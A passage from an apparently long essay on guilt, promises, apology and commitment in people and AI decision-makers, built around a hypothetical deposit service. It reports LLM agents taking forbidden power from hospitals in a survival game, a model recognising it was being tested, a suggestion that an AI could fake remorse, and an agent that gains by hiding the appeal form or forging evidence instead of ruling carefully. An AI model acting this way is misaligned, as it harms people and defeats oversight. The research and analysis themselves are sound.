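*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) tested whether people keep promises because they gave their word or because they would feel guilty about disappointing someone's expectations. Pairs of students exchanged messages, and then half of the students got new partners. Those who had to choose knew about the swap and could read what their new partner had been promised, but the new partner didn't know about it. Students who had made a promise chose to "roll", the option that helped their partner,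 73 per cent of the time when they kept the same partner and 54 per cent of the time when their new partner had received a promise from someone else. They thought both kinds of partner expected about the same, so guilt about expectations can't easily explain the difference. They seem to have cared about keeping their own word.

Ederer and Stremitzer (2014), however, found some evidence for the guilt model in *Promises and Expectations*, though the effect was small. After someone made a promise, a random device determined whether they were likely or unlikely to be able to pay. Those who turned out to be able to pay gave $7.08 on average if this had been likely, and $6.48 if it had been unlikely and their partners expected less. Without a promise, the amounts did not differ significantly.

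Dufwenberg himself then helped to test both explanations together in *Promises, Expectations & Causation* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2018). The researchers told participants that the chance of a partner swap was either 25 or 75 per cent. People who had received a promise expected more when a swap was unlikely. Yet those who still had their original partner kept their promises 51 per cent of the time when expectations were high and 58 per cent when they were low. When swaps were likely, people kept their own promises far more often than they honoured somebody else's (58 against 28 per cent), but the gap almost disappeared when swaps were unlikely (51 against 47 per cent).

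A more recent experiment with 128 people also counts against the guilt model. According to a Prague University of Economics and Business summary of Stringhi's *Guilt and Fairness* (2026), raising the stakes for the person who decides whether to trust reduced the trusted person's cooperation from 44 to 20 per cent. Stringhi had derived opposite predictions from guilt and from a dislike of unequal payoffs, and the results favoured the latter.

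On balance, people seem to keep promises more because they want to keep their word than because they would feel guilty about the other person's expectations. Emotion may still play a part, because breaking one's word may feel bad whatever anyone expected, and these experiments recorded choices and beliefs, not feelings. But the soundproofing promise doesn't require θ. The landlord will do the work if breaking his word bothers him as much as losing £201. A designer could give software a fixed penalty of this kind more easily than guilt, because the software wouldn't need to estimate what anyone expects.

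The wording and setting of a promise matter too. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), players who could send only a ready-made promise behaved much like players who could send nothing. That is discouraging for an office that relies on standard letters. But *Why a Simple Promise Makes People More Honest* (Urban, 2025) describes experiments with 7,200 people in which simple, unenforceable promises of honesty reduced lying.

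Some people keep promises mainly to avoid looking bad. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the original experiment with stricter anonymity and found much the same results, so people were probably not keeping their promises to look good to the experimenters. They may care more about what their partner thinks. In *Promises, image concerns, and excuses* (2025), people promised to do their best to split £12 equally and could then take £10 for themselves. Most kept their promises when the partner would know who was responsible, but a significant number broke them when the partner might think a computer had made the choice. Officials have a similar excuse when they can blame "the system" for a decision.

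### Signals and fakes

The angry tenant and the guilt-prone landlord benefit from their emotions only if other people can recognise them. Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported in 1993 that students who had talked for half an hour could predict better than chance who would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Reed and DeScioli filmed people talking before the same game and found that those who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, but their partners didn't reliably cooperate in response. The partners may have distrusted the smiles, or believed them and seen a chance to exploit someone.

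An angry face can make a doubtful threat more believable. Reed, DeScioli and Pinker tested this in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014), using an ultimatum game over one dollar. Before making an offer, the proposer read a demand from the responder and watched a short film of her face. When she demanded at least 70 per cent of the money, proposers offered more if she looked angry than if she looked neutral. When she demanded half, her expression made no difference, probably because people already believed she would refuse anything less.

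The experiment supports the claim that anger makes threats credible. But the responder was an actress, and her threat came from the experimenters, so the experiment also shows that acted anger can have the same effect.

Fakes reduce the value of a signal for everybody. Suppose 40 per cent of landlords would keep the soundproofing promise, and 90 per cent of those landlords have a warm, open manner. If 40 per cent of the dishonest ones have it too, a warm landlord is honest with a probability of

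0.36 / (0.36 + 0.24) = 60 per cent,

and the tenant should renew. If 70 per cent of the dishonest landlords learn to seem warm, the figure falls to 46 per cent and she should move out. The honest landlords then lose tenants because of other people's acting.

Frank expects honest people and cheats to coexist. Cheating works when cheats are rare, because people stop checking for them, but people check more carefully as cheats become common. Emotional signals can still be useful if they are hard to fake, as a blush is. A language model can easily write either a furious letter or a heartfelt assurance, so its tone is very poor evidence of what it will do.

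### What could bind an AI decision-maker

A designer could represent guilt in software as a number. Chang and Smith note in *Social Emotions and Psychological Games* that utility functions can represent the appraisals behind guilt and anger. A deposit service that subtracted 600θ from the value of a broken promise would keep the promise as reliably as a landlord with the same θ, whether or not it felt anything. For the promise to be credible, the tenant would still have to believe that the code contained this term.

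One way would be to let her read the code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program and each program can read the other's code. Suppose two players in a single prisoner's dilemma submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither can gain by changing programs. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

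The program is fragile, because one extra space in the other program's text makes it defect. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust one, which usually simulates the other program and copies its move but, with a small probability, cooperates without simulating anything. Two such programs cooperate even if their code differs, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that cooperates without simulating another. Readable code can also support bad deals, including extortion. Tennenholtz showed that it can sustain any possible outcome in which both players get at least what they could secure for themselves, even if the outcome is very lopsided.

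Nobody can yet work out from a trained network's billions of weights how it will rule in every case. Testing covers only a sample of cases, and a model may recognise that it is being tested, as the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the blackmail story. A partial solution is to keep the commitment outside the network. For example, a few lines of ordinary code could release a deposit after ten days unless the landlord has filed a claim, and anyone with some programming training could check them.

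Contracts are an older solution. In England, a landlord can place the deposit with a scheme that holds the money until the parties agree or someone decides the dispute, so the tenant doesn't have to trust the landlord's conscience. The soundproofing landlord could leave £250 with a third party, who would give it to the tenant if the work wasn't done by March. Breaking the promise would then leave the landlord with £350, less than the £400 he gets for keeping it. This works only if the third party can check the work and the contract covers what happens. *Incomplete Promises and the Norm of Keeping Promises* reports that people break promises more readily in situations the promise didn't mention, and that neutral observers find this more acceptable. An AI system normally has no money of its own, so its operator would have to provide the deposit and sign the contract.

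A service that handles many cases can also commit itself by publishing its rules. Suppose 100 landlords a year would each like to keep £200 they don't deserve, and recovering each sum costs £250. If the service drops such claims, tenants lose £20,000 a year. If it publishes a rule that it always pursues them, and five landlords test the rule, it spends £1,250. The policy is worthwhile even though each claim costs more to pursue than it recovers. A service can therefore have a practical reason to do what a single tenant would do only out of anger. The reason is weaker in cases nobody will hear about, or when the service is about to close.

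Designers can also build an agent to protect its commitments. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, compared five designs in a simulated rescue on a grid. Each agent had instructions to save one particular victim before a deadline, and could meet four others on the way. One design took any safe detour that improved its overall score. The "dutiful" design took such a detour only if it could still reach the assigned victim in time.

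Over 1,000 random grids, in the version where dangerous ground didn't slow the agents down, the dutiful agent completed 81 per cent of its assigned rescues, compared with 51 per cent for the agent without the check. It also saved slightly more people overall, 1.54 per grid against 1.36. The check therefore protected the assignment without anything like guilt. This comparison doesn't show that keeping commitments always produces better results, because the agent without the check judged each detour separately and often used up time it needed later.

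The dutiful agent's commitment is also stricter than guilt. If a hidden pipe raised the cost of soundproofing to £900, a landlord with a θ of 1 would break his promise, because he would pay only £600 to avoid the guilt. The dutiful agent refuses any detour that would make it fail its assignment, even to save two people instead of one. Its designers would have to specify which emergencies justify breaking a commitment, and they would miss some.

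The credibility of all these devices depends on who can change the system. A landlord can't simply get rid of his conscience before the rent is due, but an operator can retrain a model, edit its instructions or replace it overnight. A tenant who relies on the deposit service's promise is therefore relying on its operator. The operator could make the promise more credible by filing a record of the current model and rules with an outside body, giving notice of changes, and deciding open cases under the old rules.

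### Threats carried out by mistake

The angry tenant doesn't have to carry out her threat, because the landlord believes it and gives in. But a threat that can be triggered by accident may be carried out even if the other side believes it. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be a false alarm and told his superiors so. A machine that retaliated automatically would have made the Soviet threat more credible, but it might have started a nuclear war.

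The same trade-off applies to smaller threats. If a threat prevents losses of £10,000 a year but costs £1 million to carry out, one false alarm every 50 years makes it lose more money than it saves. Human anger often cools, and other people can persuade an angry person to back down. This makes her threats less credible, but it gives everyone time to discover a mistake.

A sensible compromise for the deposit service is to commit to a procedure and leave the penalty open. It could guarantee to investigate every missing payment within ten days and to hear from the landlord before fining him. Landlords would know they couldn't escape by stalling, and a landlord whose bank had delayed a transfer could still explain.

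### Promises made by an office

Public bodies face commitment problems too. Suppose the deposit service offers an amnesty: landlords who confess by June to past overcharging must repay the money but will not be fined. In July the service knows who overcharged and would gain by fining them after all. If landlords foresee this, few will confess, and the former tenants of the rest will get nothing back.

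An honest official might keep the promise because she would feel guilty about breaking it, but her successor, who never made it, may not feel that guilt. The students in Vanberg's experiment were less willing to honour other people's promises than their own, and officials are often replaced. Public bodies therefore need something that binds them without depending on one person's conscience.

Courts can also make promises credible. An English health authority promised Pamela Coughlan, who was severely disabled, that she could stay in her care home for as long as she chose, but later decided to close the home. In 1999 the Court of Appeal ruled the decision unlawful because it found no public interest strong enough to override the promise. Like guilt, the court's test gives weight to what someone was led to expect, but it also applies to officials who feel no guilt and made no promise themselves.

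Courts can hold companies responsible for what their software tells people, too. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, who had bought tickets after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount later. The airline argued it wasn't liable for the chatbot's statements, but the tribunal held that the company was responsible for all the information on its website.

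## Guilt, apology and repair in people and in artificial agents

Air Canada had to compensate its passenger because a tribunal ordered it to. People often put things right without an order, and guilt is one of the main reasons. Suppose a clerk at the deposit service puts a tenant's photograph in the wrong file, the tenant loses her £900, and the clerk finds the photograph months later. If the clerk feels guilty, she sees the loss as her own mistake and not just bad luck. The guilt hurts even if nobody else ever learns what happened. It makes her want to admit the mistake and get the tenant's money back, and she will probably check file numbers more carefully from then on.

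### What guilty people do

Psychologists often study guilt by leading people to think they have done some harm and watching what they do next. *A Theory of Guilt Appeals* describes an experiment by Regan, Williams and Sparling, in which a man asked people to photograph him and led some of them to believe they had damaged his camera. Soon afterwards, each participant saw a woman whose groceries were falling out of a torn bag. Fifty-five per cent of those who thought they had damaged the camera told her, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

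The link between guilt and helping appears early. In *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function*, toddlers who broke an adult's favourite toy, then confessed and tried to mend it, later helped the adult with something else more often and more quickly than the others did. Guilt also seems to lead to repair more reliably than shame does. In *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior*, people felt guilt and shame about equally strongly, but the compensation they paid was more closely linked to their guilt (coefficient 0.22) than to their shame (0.10).

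Guilt can make people generally helpful, or hard on themselves, without helping the victim. According to *Atoning Past Indulgences*, people who had recalled excluding somebody kept their arms in painfully cold water for longer than people who had recalled something neutral. Doing so may have eased their consciences, but it didn't help the person they had excluded.

When guilty people do help their victim, somebody else may be worse off. In a series of experiments reported in *What Is Moral About Guilt?* (de Hooge, Nelissen and colleagues, 2011), guilty people treated their victims better at the expense of others around them, but not at their own expense. The clerk, for example, might move the tenant's appeal to the front of the queue without working any later, so that twenty other tenants wait longer. This is a serious fault in an official, who has to be even-handed.

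In five experiments, de Hooge (2012, *The exemplary social emotion guilt*) found that wrongdoers felt less guilty and were less inclined to make amends when somebody else repaired the damage. That is reasonable with respect to the victim's loss. But if a separate department quietly compensates the tenant, the clerk may lose her motive to change how she files photographs.

A guilty person may have reason to keep quiet. *The social function of the feeling and expression of guilt* reports that guilty players gave their partners more money, but that victims punished guilty partners more if the two were close friends.

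### Whether guilt can survive among cheats

It is puzzling that guilt has lasted, because a cheater who feels guilty gives up some of the gain that a cheater who feels nothing would keep. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023; journal version in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*, 2025) studies this problem using simple software agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with the same partner.

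In the model, guilt is a penalty that an agent imposes on itself after defecting. Some agents feel it whatever their partner does (unconditional guilt). Others feel it only if their partner has done nothing wrong or also shows guilt (conditional guilt). Conditional guilt lowers an agent's payoff further, because the agent has to find out what its partner feels. Agents with either kind may defect in the first round, take the penalty and cooperate from then on. The population also contains agents that always cooperate, agents that always defect without guilt, and agents that feel guilty but keep defecting.

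Suppose two agents play ten rounds, and each time an agent cooperates, it loses 1 point and its partner gains 2. The guilt penalty is 1 point. An agent also loses 0.1 points each time it checks its partner, which it does once if the partner shows guilt and in every round if it doesn't. The table gives the totals for agents that reform after feeling guilty and for defectors that feel no guilt.

| Agent | Total against its own kind | Total against an unfeeling defector | The defector's total |
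|---|---|---|---|
| Unfeeling defector | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unconditional guilt | 8 | −10 | 18 |
| Conditional guilt | 7.9 | −1 | 0 |

A defector that feels no guilt gains 18 points from an agent with unconditional guilt, which keeps cooperating however badly its partner treats it. The defector gains nothing from an agent with conditional guilt, which sees that its partner feels no guilt and so keeps defecting too. If everyone meets everyone in a population of only defectors and agents with conditional guilt, the latter do better once they make up about 11 per cent of the population. But agents with unconditional guilt can then spread among them, because they don't lose 0.1 points for checking whether a partner feels guilt, and this allows defectors to spread again.

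Cimpeanu and colleagues ran simulations in which agents tended to copy more successful ones. When every agent interacted with every other, unconditional guilt died out. Conditional guilt became common only if checking reduced an agent's payoff very little, and it did best when the penalty was about as large as the payoff an agent gave up by cooperating. With a much smaller penalty, agents that felt guilty and kept defecting did better. A much larger penalty favoured agents that always cooperated, and defectors then exploited them.

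Guilt spread more easily when agents met only their neighbours. On a grid of 900 agents with four neighbours each, conditional guilt spread under a much wider range of penalties, because agents with guilt formed clusters and mostly met one another. In networks where a few agents had very many connections, even unconditional guilt became common if the benefits of cooperation were large.

The model generously assumes that nobody defects by accident and that nobody can fake guilt. In Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*, the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock points out that a chatbot gives up practically nothing by apologizing, and that a badly aligned AI might pretend to feel remorse and then offend again.

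The agents also have guilt from the start, so the simulations show when it can spread but not how it arises. *Normative Feeling* (Anagnou, Polani and Salge, 2025) criticises an earlier model of guilt for this and lets the effects of mood evolve from random starting points. Its agents ate from a shared food supply. When they only competed, they evolved to eat more in a bad mood, and the supply ran out. When they could also punish greedy eaters, they evolved to eat less in a bad mood. Punishment can apparently turn a bad feeling into a restraint, though a general bad mood is much cruder than guilt.

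Conditional guilt protects a player from exploitation, but it would be a poor rule for a public office. A deposit service that corrected its mistakes only for people who admitted theirs would treat each case as a contest with the tenant. It should repair its errors whatever the tenant is like. To protect itself from false complaints, it needs only to check whether the error happened.

### Building a guilt penalty

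In 2009 the roboticists Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam described an early attempt to build guilt into machines, a module for armed robots that compared the damage from each strike with the damage the robot had predicted. If the real damage was worse, a guilt score rose, and as it passed successive thresholds the robot lost the use of its more destructive weapons. The score could not fall again during the mission. The module is closer to an automatic cutoff than a feeling, but like guilt it usefully makes the robot more restrained after a harmful mistake, without waiting for an order.

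Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, put guilt into training instead. Two software agents took turns to choose between a safe payment and a 50/50 lottery, and each choice also determined what the partner received. The agent that chose got

reward = [own payoff − *w* × max(0, lottery's average payoff − partner's payoff)] / 30,

with the penalty applied only if it had picked the lottery. Dividing by 30 just rescales the numbers. Suppose the safe option pays each player 10 and the lottery pays each of them, separately, 25 or 5. The lottery averages 15, so a partner who gets 5 falls 10 short. An agent with *w* = 0 takes the lottery. With *w* = 1.118, the expected penalty is about 5.6, so the lottery is worth only 9.4 to the agent and it plays safe.

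The figure of 1.118 came from an existing study in which 40 people made similar choices in a brain scanner and rated their happiness as they went. It is how much more a participant's happiness dropped after a partner's bad result when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice.

| Weight on guilt (*w*) | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.398 |
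| 1.118 | 0.459 |
| People in the original study | 0.484 |

The match could easily be luck. The standard error of the weight is 7.39, more than six times the weight, so the human data don't establish that the weight is above zero (*p* = 0.44). The weight also originally measured points of happiness per bad result, and there is no obvious reason the same number should apply to a partner's lost money. Mehta and Shah concede the statistical weakness and treat the figure as a starting estimate. They trained the agents once for each weight, so a second run might give a different order.

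Matching people isn't obviously the right goal either, since human guilt is weak towards strangers, and a deposit service deals with almost nobody else.

### Telling an agent that it feels guilty

A simpler approach with language models is to write the guilt into the prompt. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, put four copies of a model in a 13-turn survival game. Each agent used one unit of power per turn and could draw more from a small shared battery. It could also take ten units at a time from a forbidden grid, which the prompt described as supplying human hospitals and homes.

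In some runs, an agent's guilt score rose to 10 when it used the grid, then fell by one each turn. While the score was high, the agent read in its prompt that it felt strongly guilty and had an impulse to put the mistake right. A second score produced a message of satisfaction after cooperation. In other runs, agents only read in advance that they would feel guilty if they used the grid. The table shows how often the four agents together used the grid in an average run.

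| Model and starting power | No guilt | Told in advance | Guilt and satisfaction scores | Scores plus a memory of past guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, scarce | 36.0 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, plentiful | 24.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, scarce | 31.3 | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, plentiful | 19.7 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

Guilt messages clearly reduced the harm, and they had more effect than satisfaction messages. When power was scarce, Gemini agents used the grid 8.8 times with only the guilt score and 33.1 times with only the satisfaction score. Mohammadi and Yavari's system was far more effective than advance instructions only for Qwen when power was scarce, though they draw that conclusion more broadly. When power was plentiful, instructions alone did better in both models than the scores without memory.

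The agents with plentiful power started with more than they needed to survive. In most conditions, they still took power from hospitals several times a run, and afterwards they showed something like guilt.

Their attempts at repair also failed to reach the people they had harmed. Guilty agents apologised, called meetings and gave power to one another. One planned to compensate for harming people in hospitals and homes by transferring power to its fellow agents. The game had no action for giving power back to the hospitals and homes. The agents had much the same problem as the people with the camera, whose guilt benefited whoever was nearby.

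### Apologies between language models

Apologizing for harm is easier than repairing it. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve parts of a good apology and illustrates them with a café server who is looking at his phone when he spills coffee on a customer's book. He can say he is sorry, accept the blame, explain himself, promise to put the phone away and offer a new book. The last part is actually replacing the book and putting the phone away.

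Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested whether language models act on their apologies. They gave two copies of a model the result of a round of the prisoner's dilemma and asked each whether it wanted to apologise. Each copy then saw the other's decision and chose its next move. In this version of the game, the goal is to receive as few penalty points as possible. In the standard setting, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the partner gets 10.

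GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had exploited their partner, and then cooperated 96 and 99 per cent of the time, respectively. Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated 73 per cent of the time after such an apology and 41 per cent when it hadn't apologised. Mistral Large 3 cooperated only 48 per cent of the time after apologising. It also apologised when its partner had exploited it, and in all 30 such trials with no earlier history, both copies then defected.

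In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take on some of its partner's penalty points. The table shows what happened after an agent exploited its partner. The last three columns cover only the trials with compensation.

| Model | Trials with compensation | Average transfer | Apologiser then cooperated | Partner then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
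| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |

With Gemini, compensation may have persuaded the partner to cooperate. When a Gemini agent apologised without it, the agent cooperated every time, but its partner defected in 18 of 22 trials. With Claude, both copies cooperated in 3 of 14 trials with compensation and in 9 of 16 without. The models chose when to compensate, so these comparisons don't show the effect of compensation. The transfers were also a smaller sacrifice than they seem, because the experiment ended after the next move and the transferred points never counted towards anything.

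Some of the broken promises look like confusion. In one trial, Claude transferred two points, proposed that both players choose the option that counted as defection "so we both do better", and then chose it, as it had said it would. Whatever the explanation, a tenant could not rely on such an apology to predict what the system would do next.

An apology from a deployed model is also weaker if the model carries nothing over from one case to the next, because it cannot keep a promise to do better unless somebody changes the model, its instructions or its records. Whether the apology can satisfy the person the model wronged is a separate question.

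### Planning for guilt and avoiding it

An agent that can predict its guilt can plan for it. Mohammadi and Yavari saw this in agents that knew in advance they would feel guilty. One Gemini agent decided to use the grid "despite the guilt it will cause" and then give some power to another agent to relieve the feeling. The parents in Haifa similarly treated the nursery's fine as a price for picking up their children late.

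An office sometimes needs a penalty in proportion to the harm it does. The deposit service can't avoid every honest mistake, and such a penalty makes it weigh the cost of an inspection against the risk of wronging a tenant. But no penalty makes it acceptable to forge the date on a photograph. An agent trained on a reward like Mehta and Shah's would forge the date whenever it gained more than the penalty took away. For acts like forgery, the service needs a block, such as software that prevents it from editing evidence. In the survival game, cutting off access to the grid would have reduced its use to zero, which none of the guilt conditions did.

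Guilt also gives people a reason not to find out what they have done. *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 8,000 people chose between an option that was better for themselves and one that was fairer to a stranger. According to AlphaGalileo's *Guilt makes us more prosocial*, 60 per cent chose the fairer option when they knew how the stranger would fare, but 41 per cent did when they could avoid knowing.

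Software could learn to do the same. Suppose the deposit service gets 300 rulings a year wrong by £900 each, but only 100 of the people it wrongs appeal. If all 100 succeed and the service loses £900 of reward for each, its penalty is £90,000. It could halve that penalty by ruling more carefully or by making the appeal form so hard to find that only 50 people appeal, and its reward would be the same either way.

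### Procedures that do the work of guilt

An office can get errors noticed and repaired without simulating an emotion. The simplest tool is an error log, which records each known mistake, its cause and who was affected. A log is easy to keep and, unlike guilt, doesn't fade, but someone has to act on it. British prosecutors brought cases against more than 900 people who ran local post offices, after faulty accounting software called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. Fujitsu, which supplied the software, had kept a log of known errors for years, but the accused generally didn't get to see it. To replace the clerk's urge to confess, the deposit service would need a duty to tell the tenant as soon as it logged an error in her case.

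A log also contains only the errors that somebody noticed. Audits can find others, provided independent people choose the cases at random. If auditors re-examine 400 of the 10,000 rulings, they should find about 12 errors. They can then estimate the error rate at roughly 3 per cent, give or take about 1.7 points, and conclude that most wronged people never appeal. Auditors can still miss a mistake if the service controls the file they read, so they need to contact some tenants and landlords directly.

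Mandatory redress penalises the operator for its errors, as guilt penalises a person. But if the operator pays only for errors that come to light, it still gains by hiding others. A regulator could remove this incentive by basing the bill on the audit. Each audited ruling represents 25 rulings, so the regulator would charge 25 × £900 = £22,500 for each error the auditors find. Twelve errors would make £270,000, which equals the total loss to the 300 people affected. Hiding the appeal form would then save the operator nothing. Chance differences in the audit sample could easily move the bill by £100,000 from one year to the next, so the regulator would need a larger sample or an average over several years.

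The 12 people whose cases turned up in the audit would get £10,800 between them, and the rest of the money could pay for finding and compensating the other 288. Finding them is much easier when software made the errors than when a person did. If several errors come from the same unusual inventory form, the service can search all its past cases for that form and decide those cases again. A clerk who feels guilty remembers the tenant she wronged, but can't easily find others she wronged without noticing.

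If compensation comes out of a fixed budget for handling cases, other tenants have to wait longer, as they did when the clerk moved one appeal up the queue. Compensation should instead come from the operator's own profits or from insurance whose premiums rise with the operator's errors. Otherwise the operator is in the same position as the wrongdoers de Hooge studied, who lost interest in making amends when somebody else repaired the damage.

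None of this changes how the model decides cases, but retraining can. Retraining also has a wider effect than one person's guilt, because the corrected model decides every later case. However, it can introduce new mistakes or fix only the exact cases that auditors found. Before the new version is used, testers should run it on old cases that the previous version got right, new cases with the same kind of fault, and cases where the correction shouldn't apply. If the error is serious, the operator should stop the service from deciding similar cases in the meantime, just as Arkin and Ulam's robot lost the use of its weapons before anyone had diagnosed the fault.

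Guilt may still have an advantage with mistakes that don't fit any category in the log. The clerk might keep thinking about a closed case because something about it bothers her, and then realise that the tenant had misunderstood a question. The service could look for such mistakes by having a different model reread some closed cases each month without a checklist, and sending anything odd to an experienced judge.

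## Sympathy, anger and mercy in judging cases

An experienced judge who rereads one of the deposit service's closed cases may find that the service followed every rule and still produced an unjust result. Suppose tenants who dispute a deduction must give their current address on a form, and the service sends the landlord a copy. One tenant is hiding from a violent former partner who works for the landlord, a situation the rule's author never imagined. She leaves the address blank, so the service rejects the form as incomplete and she loses her £900.

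Most judges say that feelings should play no part in their decisions. *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) collects many such statements. US federal judges swear to administer justice "without respect to persons", and Elena Kagan told senators at her Supreme Court confirmation hearing that "it's law all the way down". A judge who bends rules for people she pities applies the law unequally.

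An older ideal leaves room for compassion. Aristotle observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws are general and don't fit every case. When a law doesn't fit, he argued, the judge should decide as the lawmakers would have if they had known about the case. He called this equity and compared it to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to the shape of a stone. In *Equity and Mercy* (1993), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum connects equity with mercy. She wants a judge to follow a wrongdoer's story as closely as a reader follows a character in a novel, and to be willing to soften the punishment without denying the wrong. The tenant in hiding needs equity because the rule doesn't fit her case. A landlord who overcharged someone while his wife was ill would be asking for mercy, since he broke a rule that did apply to him.

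Judges often hear that they should notice their feelings and then put them aside. The legal scholar Maroney asks in *The Emotionally Intelligent Judge* whether emotion might sometimes improve a decision, and cites Judge Richard Posner's view that judges shouldn't try to become "emotionless, like computers". In 1970, Justice William Brennan wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, which gave people on welfare the right to a hearing before officials stopped their payments. He later credited the opinion to his empathy for people who might lose their benefits by mistake. Since then, even an official who feels nothing for a claimant has had to offer the hearing. Compassion can therefore have some of its effect through the design of a procedure, without officials having to feel it in every case.

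The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that feeling what another person feels is a poor guide to helping people. He compares empathy to a spotlight because it picks out one person, usually someone nearby, attractive or similar to ourselves, and leaves everyone else in the dark. He cites an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues about a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for treatment. Participants could move her ahead of children who had waited longer or needed the treatment more. About three-quarters of those who had tried to imagine how she felt moved her up, compared with about a third of those told to stay objective.

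Bloom prefers what he calls rational compassion, a concern for people's welfare that doesn't involve sharing their pain. His warning about empathy still applies to compassion to some extent, since a clerk who feels sorry for a tenant without sharing her pain can also move her up the queue. Another problem is that an official who can't imagine fearing discovery may never wonder why someone left an address blank.

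### How feelings change rulings

Wistrich and colleagues gave real judges six hypothetical cases, on subjects such as illegal immigration, medical marijuana and credit card debt. Each case raised a legal question whose answer shouldn't depend on how likeable a party was. In the immigration case, a man had pasted a false visa into a genuine passport, and the judges had to decide whether this counted as forging an identification card. Some judges read that he had come to kill someone for a drug cartel, and others read that he wanted to earn money for his sick daughter's treatment. The judges were more likely to call it forgery if he had come to kill someone, although his motive has no bearing on what "forging" means.

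In *Why Choose?*, Maroney accepts the experiments as strong evidence that general feelings of like and dislike can sway legal rulings, but she denies that they reveal much about judicial emotion more broadly. Her objection is fair, because liking a worried father is different from the unease that makes a judge ask why a form is incomplete, and none of the six cases tested whether such unease helps.

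Moods unrelated to a case can also affect its outcome. *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (Eren and Mocan, 2018) examined sentences for young first-time offenders in Louisiana between 1996 and 2012. Much of the state is devoted to Louisiana State University's football team, and judges gave longer sentences in the week after the team lost a game that bookmakers had predicted it would win. Unexpected wins had no effect. Neither did losses in games that bookmakers had expected to be close, upsets involving other prominent teams, or games played the week after sentencing. Each court assigns cases to its judges at random, so harsh judges weren't getting the worst offenders.

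Press reports on an earlier version of the study give the size of the effect. According to Above the Law, the study covered about 8,200 sentences by 207 judges. ABA Journal's *Louisiana juveniles got longer sentences after unexpected LSU football losses, study finds* reports that the average sentence, including probation, was 513 days and that an unexpected loss added about 35 days. The loss added 74 days if the judge had attended the university. ThinkProgress puts the increase at 46 days for Black defendants and 8 for white ones. Eren and Mocan found no racial difference in sentence length without the upset, so the bad mood may have brought out a bias that judges otherwise kept in check.

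A good team seldom loses unexpectedly, so these figures depend on a fairly small number of weekends and could be far off. But if the effect is real, the usual safeguards won't catch it, because an appeal court reviewing a sentence of 548 days can't tell that 35 of them were due to a football loss.

Anger at what a defendant did is relevant to the case, but people have trouble converting it into a penalty. In 1998 Cass Sunstein, Daniel Kahneman and David Schkade reported an experiment with 899 Texans eligible for jury service, who read about companies whose products had injured people. Some rated the company's conduct or the punishment it deserved on a scale from 0 to 6, while others set punitive damages in dollars. People from different backgrounds largely agreed in their ratings, but their awards were erratic. Because the dollar scale has no upper limit, jurors can't tell which sum corresponds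 to a rating of 5 out of 6, and two who would both give that rating might award $500,000 and $50 million.

Discussion made this worse in a later study by the same researchers, which put about 3,000 people in 500 mock juries. Deliberation raised the awards, and in about a quarter of the juries the final award was at least as high as the highest amount any member had wanted beforehand. Sunstein and his colleagues suggested having jurors rate the conduct and using a fixed schedule to convert the rating into money. The deposit service could similarly ask a panel of ordinary people to rate different kinds of overcharging and base its fines on their ratings. People's outrage would then help set the fines without making any single landlord's fine unpredictable.

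### A war crimes appeal

Emotional wording can shift some models' verdicts. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested how a model responds to sympathy in a long, realistic case. (Eric Posner, a law professor, is Judge Posner's son.) They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students.

In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, participants considered the appeal of a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes after he supplied forces that committed atrocities. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his help specifically at the crimes. Some participants received a precedent that supported the conviction, and the others received one that supported reversing it. The description of the defendant also varied. In one version he regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after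 the war, and in the other he mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. Spamann and Klöhn regarded this difference as legally irrelevant.

GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. These rates are calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report.

| Defendant | Precedent supports | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
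| Sympathetic | conviction | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Sympathetic | reversal | 80% | 60% | 83% |
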